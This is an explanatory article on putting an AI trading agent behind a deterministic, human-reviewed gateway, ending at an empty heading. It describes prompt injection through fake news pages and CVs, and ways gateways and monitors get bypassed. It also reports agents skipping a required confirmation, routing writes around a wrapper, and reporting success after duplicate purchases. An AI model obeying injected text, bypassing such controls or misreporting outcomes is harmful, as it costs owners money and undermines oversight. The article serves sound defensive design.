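# Routing an AI agent's requests through isolated, human-reviewed systems instead of giving it direct access

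## Why a model's requests are sent through a separate system

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot buy a share, pay a bill or change a customer's record. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. Developers now connect agents to mailboxes, databases and brokerage accounts, so the text a model produces can move real money.

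The harm a bad piece of text can do depends on how the agent is connected to other systems. A developer can give the agent a credential (a key, password or token that gives its holder access to an account). Alternatively, the developer can use a gateway, a separate system that receives the agent's requests, decides whether to allow them, and is the only one able to carry them out. People write or review the gateway's code, and the agent cannot change it. Researchers have largely settled on this approach. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper about agents for industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model (one that always gives the same answer to the same request) as the dominant pattern of defence.

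An AI assistant might read financial news and manage a $50,000 share account for one owner. The account is with an ordinary broker, which accepts orders over the internet from any program that presents the right key. The owner wants the assistant to buy or sell shares when news affects the companies in the account, without a phone call each time.

### From text to a trade

Suppose the owner types a request to check the news and adjust the holdings if necessary. The application, meaning the software around the model, has a list of tools to offer. Each entry on the list gives a tool's name, what it is for and what arguments it takes. One tool fetches news and another places orders. The loop then runs like this:

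1. The application sends the model the owner's message and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and its arguments. Here it names the news tool and a company.
3. The application fetches the articles and sends them to the model, along with the conversation so far.
4. The model returns another tool call, this time to buy 20 shares of that company.
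5. The application runs the code behind the order tool, the broker fills the order at $150 a share, and the application sends the result back to the model.
6. The model returns ordinary text, a summary for the owner, and the loop ends.

The model takes no part in step 5, when the money moves. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange, in which the model produces the call and the application then executes the code. Ordinary software therefore always controls what happens between the request and its effect, and the whole design consists of using that control well.

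That software also has to handle problems unrelated to attackers. If the connection drops just after the broker accepts the order, the application may have no record of whether the purchase went through. Running the call again could buy 40 shares instead of 20. OpenAI's *Functions*, a guide to the company's interface for agents, tells developers to store the results of calls that have side effects, and to check the outcome before repeating a call whose result they didn't save.

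The developer's application does not run every tool. Anthropic runs some, such as web search, on its own servers and usually passes the results to the model before the application receives anything. A news article can therefore reach the assistant without passing through any software the owner controls. The order still has to pass through the application if the order tool runs there.

### Three ways to buy a share

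The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the brokerage key. The developer puts the key in a file the agent can read, adds a tool that runs any command on a computer, and lets the agent write its own messages to the broker. This is quick to build and very flexible, but the agent can then do whatever the key allows, including withdrawing the $50,000 if the key covers withdrawals. The agent can also leak the key, since a model can copy any text it has read into its output.

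A thin wrapper is a small program that holds the key and forwards whatever the agent sends. It keeps the key out of the model's reach, but it doesn't protect the money, even though it sits between the agent and the broker. It forwards an order for $50,000 of one obscure stock just as it forwards an order for 20 shares of a large company. If it forwards withdrawal requests as well, the agent can still do almost everything it could do with the key.

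A gateway also holds the key, but it checks each request against a set of rules before contacting the broker. If the owner has set a limit of $5,000 per order, the gateway forwards the $3,000 order for 20 shares but refuses an order for $50,000. The model receives the refusal like any other result and can respond to it, perhaps with a smaller order. A gateway can also hold a request until the owner has looked at it.

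The wrapper and the gateway can look identical to the model. Anthropic explains that the model receives only a tool's description and the result of each call, never the code behind it. A person who judges a product by its list of tools can't tell them apart either. A tool called "place order" might run a dozen checks or none, and the only way to find out is to read the code or test it.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a community that works on software security, names the problem with the first two arrangements. Excessive agency is the weakness that lets unexpected or manipulated output from a model cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In its example, an assistant only needs to summarise email, but the developer chose a plugin that can also send it. A plugin is an outside service described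 to a model in a form that lets the model request its operations. A malicious email could then get the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for the next edition of its list of risks to applications built on language models, which ranks excessive agency third.

A gateway's checks can help an agent finish its work, although somebody has to write the rules, and they will sometimes block a trade that the owner would have liked. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added short Python checks that inspected a tool call's arguments and the state of the database before each action. The benchmark's own tools permitted actions that broke policy, and it scored agents on the final state of the records, so a single wrong change could make a task fail without raising an error. Blocking such changes raised the proportion of tasks that agents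 completed. Similarly, if an assistant using the share account misreads a price and tries to buy 2,000 shares instead of 20, a refusal could let it correct the number and try again.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

Writing the limit into the prompt instead ("Never place an order above $5,000") takes almost no effort, and models often follow such instructions. But the model reads that rule along with all the other text it is given, some of which comes from strangers.

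Prompt injection is text, placed in material a model reads, that gets the model to follow someone other than its user. The assistant reads news all day, and anyone can publish a web page that looks like news. Such a page could hide a line telling AI systems that the owner has approved an urgent purchase of a certain stock. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview.

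The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. As David C points out, a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give priority to certain instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither method guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the data.

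*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which prompt-based defences helped some models and not others. On vulnerable models, attackers got around the defences by rewording the attack to avoid telltale keywords. The paper also argues that when a message in an agent's memory claims to come from someone in authority, nothing in the message can prove the claim. A smarter model might be more suspicious, but the proof still has to come from outside the text, for instance from a signature that other software checks.

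An agent with direct access can also cause problems when no attacker is involved. Denton's 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a journalist, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without first asking for confirmation, which it was supposed to do. An agent that is responsible for asking can skip that step. If a gateway holds every purchase until the owner confirms it, the check no longer depends on the agent.

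The instruction is still useful, because an assistant told about the $5,000 limit will waste less time on orders the gateway will refuse. But it is sensible to plan for the instruction failing at some point. David C equates the worst case of prompt injection with giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. If the agent has the brokerage key, the attacker would have access to the account. With a gateway, the attacker could only place orders of up to $5,000 for whatever the rules allow, which is still bad but much better.

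### Four things "human-reviewed" can mean

A system may be called human-reviewed because people wrote or checked the gateway's code, or because they vetted a plugin before admitting it, an issue that became prominent with the plugins for GPT-4. The term may also mean that a person approves each request, or that someone audits the records afterwards. A product can have any one of these without the others, so a buyer should ask which ones it has.

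Two engineers might review every line of the gateway's code, including the rule that orders must stay under $5,000. The gateway could then run for a year and place hundreds of orders without a person seeing any of them beforehand.

Even if the owner approves every order on a phone, the approval doesn't protect them from bugs in unchecked code that runs afterward. For example, the screen could show an order for 20 shares, but a bug could multiply the number by ten and send the broker an order for 200.

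Vetting a plugin covers the service only as it was on the day of the inspection, and its operator can change the code later. Customers can also make mistakes. OWASP describes a case in which developers tried out a plugin, replaced it with a better one and forgot to remove the first one, so the agent could still call it. Even a plugin that works as intended will carry out an unwise request, because the people who vetted it assessed the service and not how an agent would use it.

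An audit happens after the money has gone, so OWASP lists logging and monitoring as measures that limit damage rather than prevent it. They are still useful, because a person who notices a strange trade can stop the agent before it makes another. An audit is stronger when it uses records the gateway did not produce, such as the broker's statement, because a faulty gateway may write faulty logs.

Code review is the hardest of the four kinds of review to do without, because the gateway's code determines which plugins the agent can reach, what the approval screen shows and what goes into the log. If that code is wrong, people doing the other three kinds of review may all be checking the wrong thing.

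### The older ideas behind the design

Security engineers worked out most of this long before language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's concern about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program he liked. An agent that has read a web page containing malicious instructions is in much the same position, because it already has legitimate access.

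The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. For the share account, this means that the agent cannot edit the gateway's rules, no other route leads to the broker, and a reviewer can read the whole gateway. A developer can easily break the second requirement by accident, for example by leaving a copy of the brokerage key in a folder that the agent can open, which would let it bypass the gateway.

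Anderson described a Honeywell computer that failed the test. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended this check whenever its operating system acted on a program's behalf. Counting the operating system as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to check completely, and people testing the system's security had already broken in several times. The same argument applies to a model's requests. Anything that can bypass the check is part of the trusted code, the software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and every addition to that code makes the reviewers' job harder.

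In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew design principles from the experience of that period, two of which matter most here. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires, so if the assistant's job is to trade, it gets no power to withdraw money. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the owner cancels the assistant's permission at noon, a gateway still relying on a nine o'clock check will keep placing orders.

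A gateway is very nearly what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "protected subsystem", a set of programs that alone can access certain data and that other programs can call only at designated entry points.

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), complete mediation requires that the model reach its tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, and that the monitor decide one request at a time. The last condition matters because models can issue several tool calls at once. For example, if an account has $6,000 in cash and a limit of $5,000 per order, a monitor that checks two $4,000 orders against the same balance will approve both, even though the account cannot cover them.

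A gateway can pass all these tests and still use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had special permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records were stored. One user named the billing file for the output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

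The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to show which it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user could then pass the compiler only the access he already had.

A gateway that serves many customers can make the same mistake. Its key works for every account, so if a request can name any account number, an agent working for one customer can trade in another's account. The gateway has to check that the customer is allowed to make the request, not only that its own key will work. A simple precaution is to leave the account number out of the request and take it from the customer's login. OpenAI, for a different reason, similarly advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the application already knows.

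Even then, some of the model's confusion remains. The reference monitor in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* rejected all 750 records that attackers had forged, altered, replayed or left unsigned, and in 1,350 trials it never deleted a file outside the permitted scope. The paper notes that these results show the checks worked as intended, not how well they would withstand new attacks. In 31 of 42 trials of a confused-deputy attack, the system still deleted files inside the permitted scope, because the monitor could check whether a deletion was allowed but not whether anyone wanted it. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor with mathematically proved components, acknowledges the same limit, that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy.

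Anderson's panel worried mostly about secrets. With a share account, the greater danger is a wrong trade or a false record. The closest precedent for guarding against that is a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that security research had served the military's need for confidentiality and neglected the integrity of data, which businesses depend on. They proposed a policy built on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

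In a well-formed transaction, users change financial records only by running a certified procedure that keeps the records consistent. For example, a clerk moves $100 by running a transfer that takes it from one account and adds it to another, rather than by typing in new balances. Separation of duties means that no one person controls a whole transaction, so the employee who orders the goods cannot also approve the payment. Clark and Wilson extended this to the procedures by barring whoever certifies a procedure from running it.

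Both rules suit an agent. The order tool is the certified procedure, which the assistant may run but not rewrite. Separation of duties is harder to apply because a private investor has no second employee. The assistant proposes the trade, so something else must authorise it. The gateway can approve a $3,000 order under its rules, but the owner must personally approve a larger one. Having the same model check its own order can catch a slip, but the hidden line in the news article would still be in the text it reads and could mislead it again.

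## Choosing which actions to withhold and defining what the model may request

Before putting a gateway in front of the share account, a developer has to know everything the agent could do without one. Listing effects, such as "cash leaves the account", helps more than listing tools, because one tool can have several effects and several tools can have the same effect.

The agent's credentials are a better starting point than its tools for listing the actions to withhold. If the order tool only buys and sells shares but the broker's key also allows withdrawals, withdrawals belong on the list. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what an agent at a financial firm may do and the controls that contain it. If a firm's policy grants read-only access but the agent's credential can also write, the record must show the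 conflict.

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes. Reading and calculating come first, followed by drafts, internal notes and messages to outsiders, with payments near the end. The last two classes are changing access permissions and creating further agents, both of which can expand what the agent can do next. Each record names the prohibited classes as well as the permitted ones, so a tester can try the prohibited actions and see whether anything stops them.

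### Grading each effect

The developer then asks whether anyone can undo each effect, how much it could cost and who would pay.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A completed share purchase doesn't meet these requirements because the seller already has the money. The buyer can sell the shares, but only at the new price.

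Waghmare and Sufi grade tool calls from R0 to R4. R0 covers calls that only read, while R4 covers sending content to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise. R2 is for actions whose effects someone can correct, apart from a limited difference that the owner accepts. Buying a volatile stock may not qualify for R2, because nobody knows how far the price might fall before the owner sells.

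Waghmare and Sufi don't offer reversibility as a substitute for judging severity, so the possible loss needs its own column. With no limits in place yet, the inventory for the $50,000 account might look like this:

| Effect | Can anyone undo it? | Largest loss | Who bears it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the holdings | Nothing to undo, unless the data leaks | Privacy | Owner | Allow |
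| Buy with cash in the account | Only by selling at the new price | $50,000 | Owner | Allow on request |
| Sell holdings | Only by buying back at the new price | Missed gains, and possibly tax | Owner | Allow on request |
| Withdraw cash | Not without the recipient's or a bank's help | $50,000 | Owner | Withhold |
| Borrow from the broker to trade | The debt outlasts the trade | More than $50,000 | Owner, then broker | Withhold |
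| Change the login or contact details | Perhaps, through the broker's staff | The whole account | Owner | Withhold |
| Email a stranger | No | Whatever the email reveals | Owner and anyone it mentions | Withhold |

Grades copied from the tools' own descriptions may be wrong. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications find and call outside tools, and which lets a tool's maker attach hints, for example that the tool only reads data or that it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into grades and compared them with their own draft grades for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, partly because no combination of hints means "someone can make this good". The draft grades were debatable too. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67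 were higher. For a small account, choosing the higher grade when in doubt has little downside.

Harmless effects can also combine into a harmful one. An agent can read its owner's data and then fetch a web page whose address contains that data, which sends it to whoever runs the site even though both actions look like reads. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once the agent has read something, raises to R4 any call that can send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The guard would have paused all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, while a simple rule that paused every write would have caught 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

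### Looking for second routes

Withholding an action does not prevent its effect if the agent can cause that effect another way. *Metis* (2026), a paper about software that checks agents' tool calls, points out that tools with different checks can produce equivalent effects, so a gate's specification must state which routes it covers.

An agent might have several ways to trade in the share account. If a browser is still logged in to the broker, the agent can click "buy" on the website. With a shell, a tool for running commands on a computer, it can search for a copy of the key or write its own program to contact the broker. If the owner has a financial adviser who acts on emailed instructions, an agent with access to the owner's mailbox can trade by emailing the adviser.

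An agent may take a second route even when no attacker encourages it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, gave a small open model a wrapper for calls that change data, but left the direct calls available. The model sent 503 of its 823 write requests around the wrapper, although most of those requests failed. When the researchers blocked direct writes, no requests got around the wrapper. The block barely hindered the model, which made the same call through the wrapper after 14 of the 16 rejections.

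For each withheld effect, the developer can ask how a person at the agent's computer, with all the agent's logins, would cause it. The developer also has to consider routes that involve other agents. Hsu and colleagues warn that a group of agents can complete an action that none could complete alone, with one retrieving data, another preparing a transaction and a third submitting it. Closing some routes requires a change outside the software, such as asking the adviser to phone the owner before acting on any email.

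### Writing a request that leaves little to interpret

That leaves a short list of actions the agent may request. For the share account, three might be enough: buy a fund, sell a fund and cancel an order. The gateway rejects any other request.

Each operation takes typed arguments, so every field accepts only a certain kind of value. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes orders with strictly typed fields for side (buy or sell), size, limit price and time in force (how long the order stays open). Brokers' own interfaces already work like this. Public, a US broker, accepts only BUY or SELL as the side and offers four order types. The gateway's form should be smaller than a broker's, which serves every customer and includes options and trading outside normal hours.

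Units need particular care. If the model sends 1800 and the fund costs $45, the gateway could read it as $1,800 or as 1,800 shares, which would cost $81,000. Public has separate fields for the number of shares and the dollar amount, and an order can use only one. Alpaca, another broker, rejects an order that fills in both. A gateway can avoid the choice by offering a single field called "amount_usd".

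The gateway should not have to interpret free text. Reading an instruction such as "buy some of the technology fund if it looks cheap" would require a language model, which would then become part of the trusted code. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of trading agents, every order includes a short written reason, but the execution software rejects orders that break position limits or name a stock outside the permitted set. The gateway can log a written reason but should never act on it.

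A request can have the right form and still be wrong. Yin Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders. With strict formatting, every model produced correctly formed orders every time, but the best model got the meaning right only 81% of the time. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and a model ordered avocado on both. Stronger models presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but no type check would catch the ones they still make. A gateway can at least check a request against a catalogue, so the model can't order a fund that doesn't exist.

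The gateway should look up any fact it can get from a better source than the model. It takes the account from the owner's login to avoid the confused-deputy problem. Alpaca's *Create an Order for an Account* makes this easy by putting the account number in the web address, separate from the order. The price should come from the broker, because the model may have read an old or fake price in an article. The gateway also needs the broker's figures for cash and holdings, or the model could place an order to sell shares the owner doesn't have.

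### Making sure a retry cannot buy twice

Suppose the gateway sends an order and the connection times out. If the gateway then finds no record of the order and resends it, the order may be placed twice, because the first one may only have been slow.

Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking the broker's records cannot solve the problem unless the delay has a known limit. The first order may be lost, or it may go through after a delay δ. If a completed order takes a time λ to appear in the records, they look identical in both cases until δ + λ has passed. An agent that always completes the purchase when the first order is lost must send a second order within some time T. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent will also send a second order when the first is only delayed, and the owner buys twice.

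The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the order. A service that supports these keys carries out the order at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. The sender can therefore resend the order under the same key until it gets a response.

Jiapeng Li tested nine recent models on simulated services. When a write had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. The rate rose to 56% when the original request was still on its way. In a further comparison, letting every service accept keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so an owner can't rely on the agent's summary to reveal a double purchase.

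The model should not be the only source of the key. In Trofimov and Novikov's 17-case pilot, model-supplied keys didn't noticeably reduce harm, because the model often gave the same operation a new key when it retried. The models in Jiapeng Li's study were better at reusing keys, but every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had first left out the key or had changed it on the retry.

Deriving the key from the order's contents has the opposite problem, because two separate orders can get the same key. An owner who buys $1,800 of the same fund in January and again in February wants both purchases. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that keys derived this way would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but would also have matched writes the task required in 30 cases. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) defines a good key as one that stays the same across repeats of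 one intended effect and changes for a different effect.

A sensible design has the gateway create the key when it first records a request, store it before contacting the broker, and do all the resending itself. If the model makes an identical request during the same task, the gateway returns the status of the first one and asks the owner before treating it as a second purchase. This will occasionally delay a purchase the owner wanted, but a delay is usually better than an unwanted purchase. The developer also has to confirm that the broker rejects repeated keys, because otherwise the key won't prevent duplicate purchases.

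### A complete request for $1,800 of a fund

Suppose the assistant decides to buy $1,800 of a fund with the made-up symbol XMPL, which trades on an exchange like a share. The model fills in three fields and the gateway adds the rest:

| Field | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| operation | buy_fund | Model, from a list of three |
| fund | XMPL | Model, from the owner's list of permitted funds |
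| amount_usd | 1800.00 | Model |
| request_key | 7f3c-0192 | Gateway, created once and sent with every retry |
| task | T-204 | Gateway, from the current session |
| account | The owner's account | Gateway, from the login |
| side | BUY | Gateway, from the operation |
| order_type | MARKET | Gateway, fixed |
| time_in_force | DAY | Gateway, fixed |
| market_session | CORE (normal hours) | Gateway, fixed |
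| price_usd | 45.00 at 10:31:07 | Gateway, from the broker |
| estimated_shares | 40 | Gateway, calculated |
| cash_available_usd | 6000.00 | Gateway, from the broker |
| shares_already_held | 60 | Gateway, from the broker |
| expires_at | 10:36:07 | Gateway |
| interface_version | 12 | Gateway, recorded when the model wrote the request |

According to thinkorswim's *Notional Orders*, a dollar order buys up to the stated amount, and the platform estimates the number of shares from the current market price. If the price rises before the order fills, the owner gets slightly fewer shares but doesn't spend more than $1,800.

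Some of these fields never go to the broker. The gateway uses the cash and holdings for its own checks, including numerical limits, and can show the completed request to the owner if the purchase needs approval.

### Proposing and carrying out

The model's three fields are only a proposal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) divides the process into three steps: the model proposes an action from a fixed list, a policy checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into a real call.

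They define a finite action calculus as a tuple F = (A, T, P, σ). A is a finite set of action types, T is a system of types for the parameters, P is a set of policy conditions, and σ is the authorisation function:

σ : A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

For the share account, A contains the three operations, T requires amounts in dollars and cents, and P includes the limit on order size. The context holds facts about the situation, such as who is logged in.

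Bhattarai and Vu prove that no sequence of outputs from the model can cause the system to execute an action outside A, or one for which σ returns "deny". The proof assumes that σ is deterministic, contains no language model, checks every action and is implemented correctly. The conclusion follows almost immediately from those conditions, so the theorem can't show that any particular gateway is safe and is more useful as a list of conditions to verify.

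If σ reads the cash balance from a field the model filled in, the model can control the decision even though σ is deterministic. The adapter runs after the decision, so a bug in it could still alter an approved order. Bhattarai and Vu include the adapters in the trusted code.

The theorem also doesn't establish that a permitted action is wise. If a fake article leads the model to predict that XMPL is about to double, the request for $1,800 is still well formed and within the limit, so σ allows it. Bhattarai and Vu accept this and distinguish authorisation from overall safety, noting that someone with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

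A stricter design would make the agent settle its whole plan before it reads anything from outside. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this, along with giving the executing part only the tool it needs for the current step. The paper acknowledges that such an agent adapts less easily to unexpected events. That is a serious drawback for an assistant that reacts to news, since it can't know what to buy before it reads the articles. The assistant can still propose one trade at a time and leave the execution to the gateway.

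### When a valid request changes meaning

Time can pass between when the model proposes an action and when the system executes it, for instance because the owner is asleep and hasn't approved it. If the software that handles the request changes in the meantime, the same valid call can do something different, as Kim and Kang (2026) show in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*.

One of their examples is GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code repositories. A call that creates a repository without specifying its privacy makes it private in version 1.4.0 but public in version 1.3.0. A model that has read the newer description can reasonably leave the privacy setting out. If an operator goes back to the older version while the call is waiting, the repository will be public, even though the model made no mistake and nobody altered the call. In another test, Kim and Kang changed a made-up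 tool's default while 12 calls from a hosted model were waiting for permission, and all 12 had the new effect.

Comparing a tool's descriptions across releases doesn't always reveal a change in its behavior. One release of DBHub, a database tool, let a call alter data even in read-only mode. A later release rejected the call, though the relevant description was the same.

Kim and Kang's remedy is formation-consistent dispatch. When the model forms a call, trusted software records the tool description the model saw, the arguments and the exact version of the program behind the tool. The call goes to that version while it remains available. If the operator retires that version, the call may go to one replacement, but only if the software named the replacement when the model formed the call and has evidence that this particular call's effects stay within what the call was meant to do. A final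 check confirms the version just before the call takes effect.

In a comparison using the two GitHub versions, three calls specified a private store and three omitted the setting. Kim and Kang's method completed the three explicit calls and blocked the others. Insisting on the original version blocked all six, while approving the replacement for every call completed all six but made three stores public. The method requires someone to write and review a profile of the code behind each tool, and its protection depends on that profile being right. Four profiles handled 29 of 32 releases automatically, and the other three releases needed further attention.

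A private investor can get most of the benefit with less effort. Public's interface assumes normal trading hours if an order doesn't name a session, so the gateway always names one in case that default changes. Software can still ignore an explicit value, as an older version of a Microsoft Azure tool did with the relevant setting, so the request also records an interface version. If the version has changed by the time the gateway is ready to act, the gateway can discard the request and let the model make a new one.

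### Narrow operations and the pressure to widen them

With only three operations, the assistant can't buy a bond, respond to a takeover offer or move cash to an account that pays more interest. Bhattarai and Vu see this restriction as an advantage. They argue that any useful deployment limits its agent somehow, and that a developer can add any legitimate action to the list, as long as nobody adds unlimited free-form execution. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't establish how much protection each restriction provides.

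In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared three interfaces to web applications with 44 known security flaws. They built the interfaces without looking at the flaws, and their attacker was a malicious user giving instructions to an agent. The first interface exposed every documented operation with its original parameters. It supported 92% of 50 legitimate tasks and left 95% of the flaws exploitable. The second offered one tool per business task, with restricted arguments. It supported 84% of the tasks and left 91% of the flaws exploitable. The narrowest accepted a request in ordinary language, which a model on the server converted into typed values. It supported only 46% of the tasks and left 39% of the flaws exploitable.

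Moving from the widest interface to the middle one therefore gave up four legitimate tasks to close two flaws, which is a poor trade. Restricting the arguments also helped. Yang and colleagues looked at the 21 tasks that all three interfaces supported, which corresponded to 17 flaws. Attackers could exploit 16 of these flaws through the widest interface and 9 through the narrowest, mostly because the typed values left no room for the malicious input. The exact numbers depend on the researchers' own interfaces, but they suggest that a developer should tighten the arguments before removing useful operations.

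Ordinary use creates pressure to widen the interface. Each refused request annoys the owner, who doesn't see the losses a narrow interface prevents and so keeps adding exceptions. Hsu and colleagues observe that an agent's limits can disappear this way without anyone deciding to remove them. At Stripe, a payments company, one internal service connects agents to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams change their agents continuously. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, adding a more consequential class of action would normally void the agent's record.

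An owner can follow the same rule by putting every proposed addition through the inventory again, including changes to arguments. Replacing the list of permitted funds with a box that accepts any symbol would add no new operation and barely change the tool list, but it would let the assistant buy any stock the broker offers, including the obscure one in the fake article.

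## How GPT-4 plugins and later frameworks separate the model from outside services

An owner who wants an assistant to trade will probably start from a framework, because that is much easier than writing all the software around the model. A framework is ready-made software that shows the model what outside services exist, delivers its requests and returns the replies. It determines where credentials are stored and how requests reach a service, but it usually doesn't check whether a request is a good idea. A bad order can therefore pass through a carefully built framework to a service that fills every order it receives.

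The best-known early framework was the plugin system that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2023, the same month it released GPT-4. OpenAI discontinued the system in April 2024, according to Coursera, but its successors kept much of its structure, and OpenAI brought back the name in 2026.

### A call to a 2023 plugin, step by step

Suppose the broker that holds the $50,000 account had offered a plugin for placing orders. (Public had a plugin in the GPT-4 period, but described it as an "investment exploration tool".) The broker's developers would have started with an API, the set of requests a service accepts from other programs, and then written two files, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained. The OpenAPI specification lists the API's operations and their arguments in a standard format. The manifest is shorter and holds the plugin's name, a link to the specification, the type of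 login, and two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, traced what happened from there. For an order of $1,800 of XMPL, the steps would have been:

1. The owner installed the plugin from OpenAI's store and enabled it for a conversation.
2. OpenAI's software copied the model's description and the list of operations into the context, which is all the text the model has in front of it when it writes.
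3. The owner asked ChatGPT to buy $1,800 of XMPL.
4. The model judged from the description that the request needed the plugin, and wrote a call with an operation and its arguments.
5. OpenAI's servers sent the call to the broker's server.
6. The broker's server ran its own code, placed or refused the order, and sent back a reply.
7. OpenAI's software added the reply to the context, and the model wrote an answer for the owner.

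This is the ordinary tool-call loop, except that two companies shared the work. OpenAI ran the application and the broker ran the tool.

Most of the model's information about a service came from a few lines of English. The plugin for Kayak, a travel site, gave the model a one-sentence description about searching flights, stays and rental cars. According to a note in the plugin's specification, the service would approximate the origin if the model left out the departure field. That is helpful in a flight search, but a broker that guessed missing values could buy the wrong thing.

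Retries were another hazard. OpenAI's 2023 documentation, which a Korean blog reposted as *OpenAI API*, warned that the model might retry a failed request up to ten times. A broker's plugin would therefore have needed a way to recognise repeated orders.

### Who held the keys and who had read the code

The broker kept its internal passwords on its own server, but it also needed proof of whose account each order was for. Services usually handle this with OAuth, a standard in which the user signs in on the service's own page and the service issues a token that grants limited access. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* describes how this works in GPT Actions, the plugins' direct successor, which has a similar structure. OpenAI stores the developer's secret in encrypted form and attaches the user's token to each request. OpenAI therefore holds a credential for the account, and that credential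 doesn't have to be given to the model.

Like a thin wrapper, this arrangement keeps the credential from the model but still attaches it to every call the model makes, including calls it shouldn't make.

OpenAI wrote the platform's code, and the broker would have written the plugin's. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, but each developer hosted its own service and could change it later. Iqbal and colleagues recommended that the platform host the source code instead, so that it could review every update. OpenAI warned that it would remove plugins that changed, and it required developers to authenticate users before acting for them and to build a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data. These rules were sensible but depended on enforcement. Iqbal and colleagues called the review process "frail" and took some developers' experience as a sign that OpenAI didn't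 fully enforce its restrictions.

### The two plugins OpenAI ran itself

OpenAI hosted a web browser and a Python interpreter, and it could limit these far more tightly than anyone else's plugin.

The browser could send GET requests, which fetch pages, but not POST requests, which usually submit forms. ChatGPT could read an article but couldn't submit an order form. The browser also ran in an isolated service, away from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI said the GET limit reduced certain risks but didn't eliminate them, and fetching a page can indeed still leak data.

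The Python interpreter ran code that the model had written. OpenAI put the interpreter in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code can reach. The code had temporary disk space, a cap on resources and no internet access. If the owner uploaded a spreadsheet of past trades, the code could calculate the returns, but it could not connect to the broker. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits made the tool less useful but thought they were the right initial trade-off.

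OpenAI described third-party plugins as a "safety-first" method for connecting the model to the outside world. That description is partly justified, because a named operation on a known server is easier to control than arbitrary code with a network connection. But OpenAI couldn't cut off a broker's plugin from outside services the way it could remove internet access from its own interpreter, because the plugin's purpose would be to place orders.

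### Where the separation stopped

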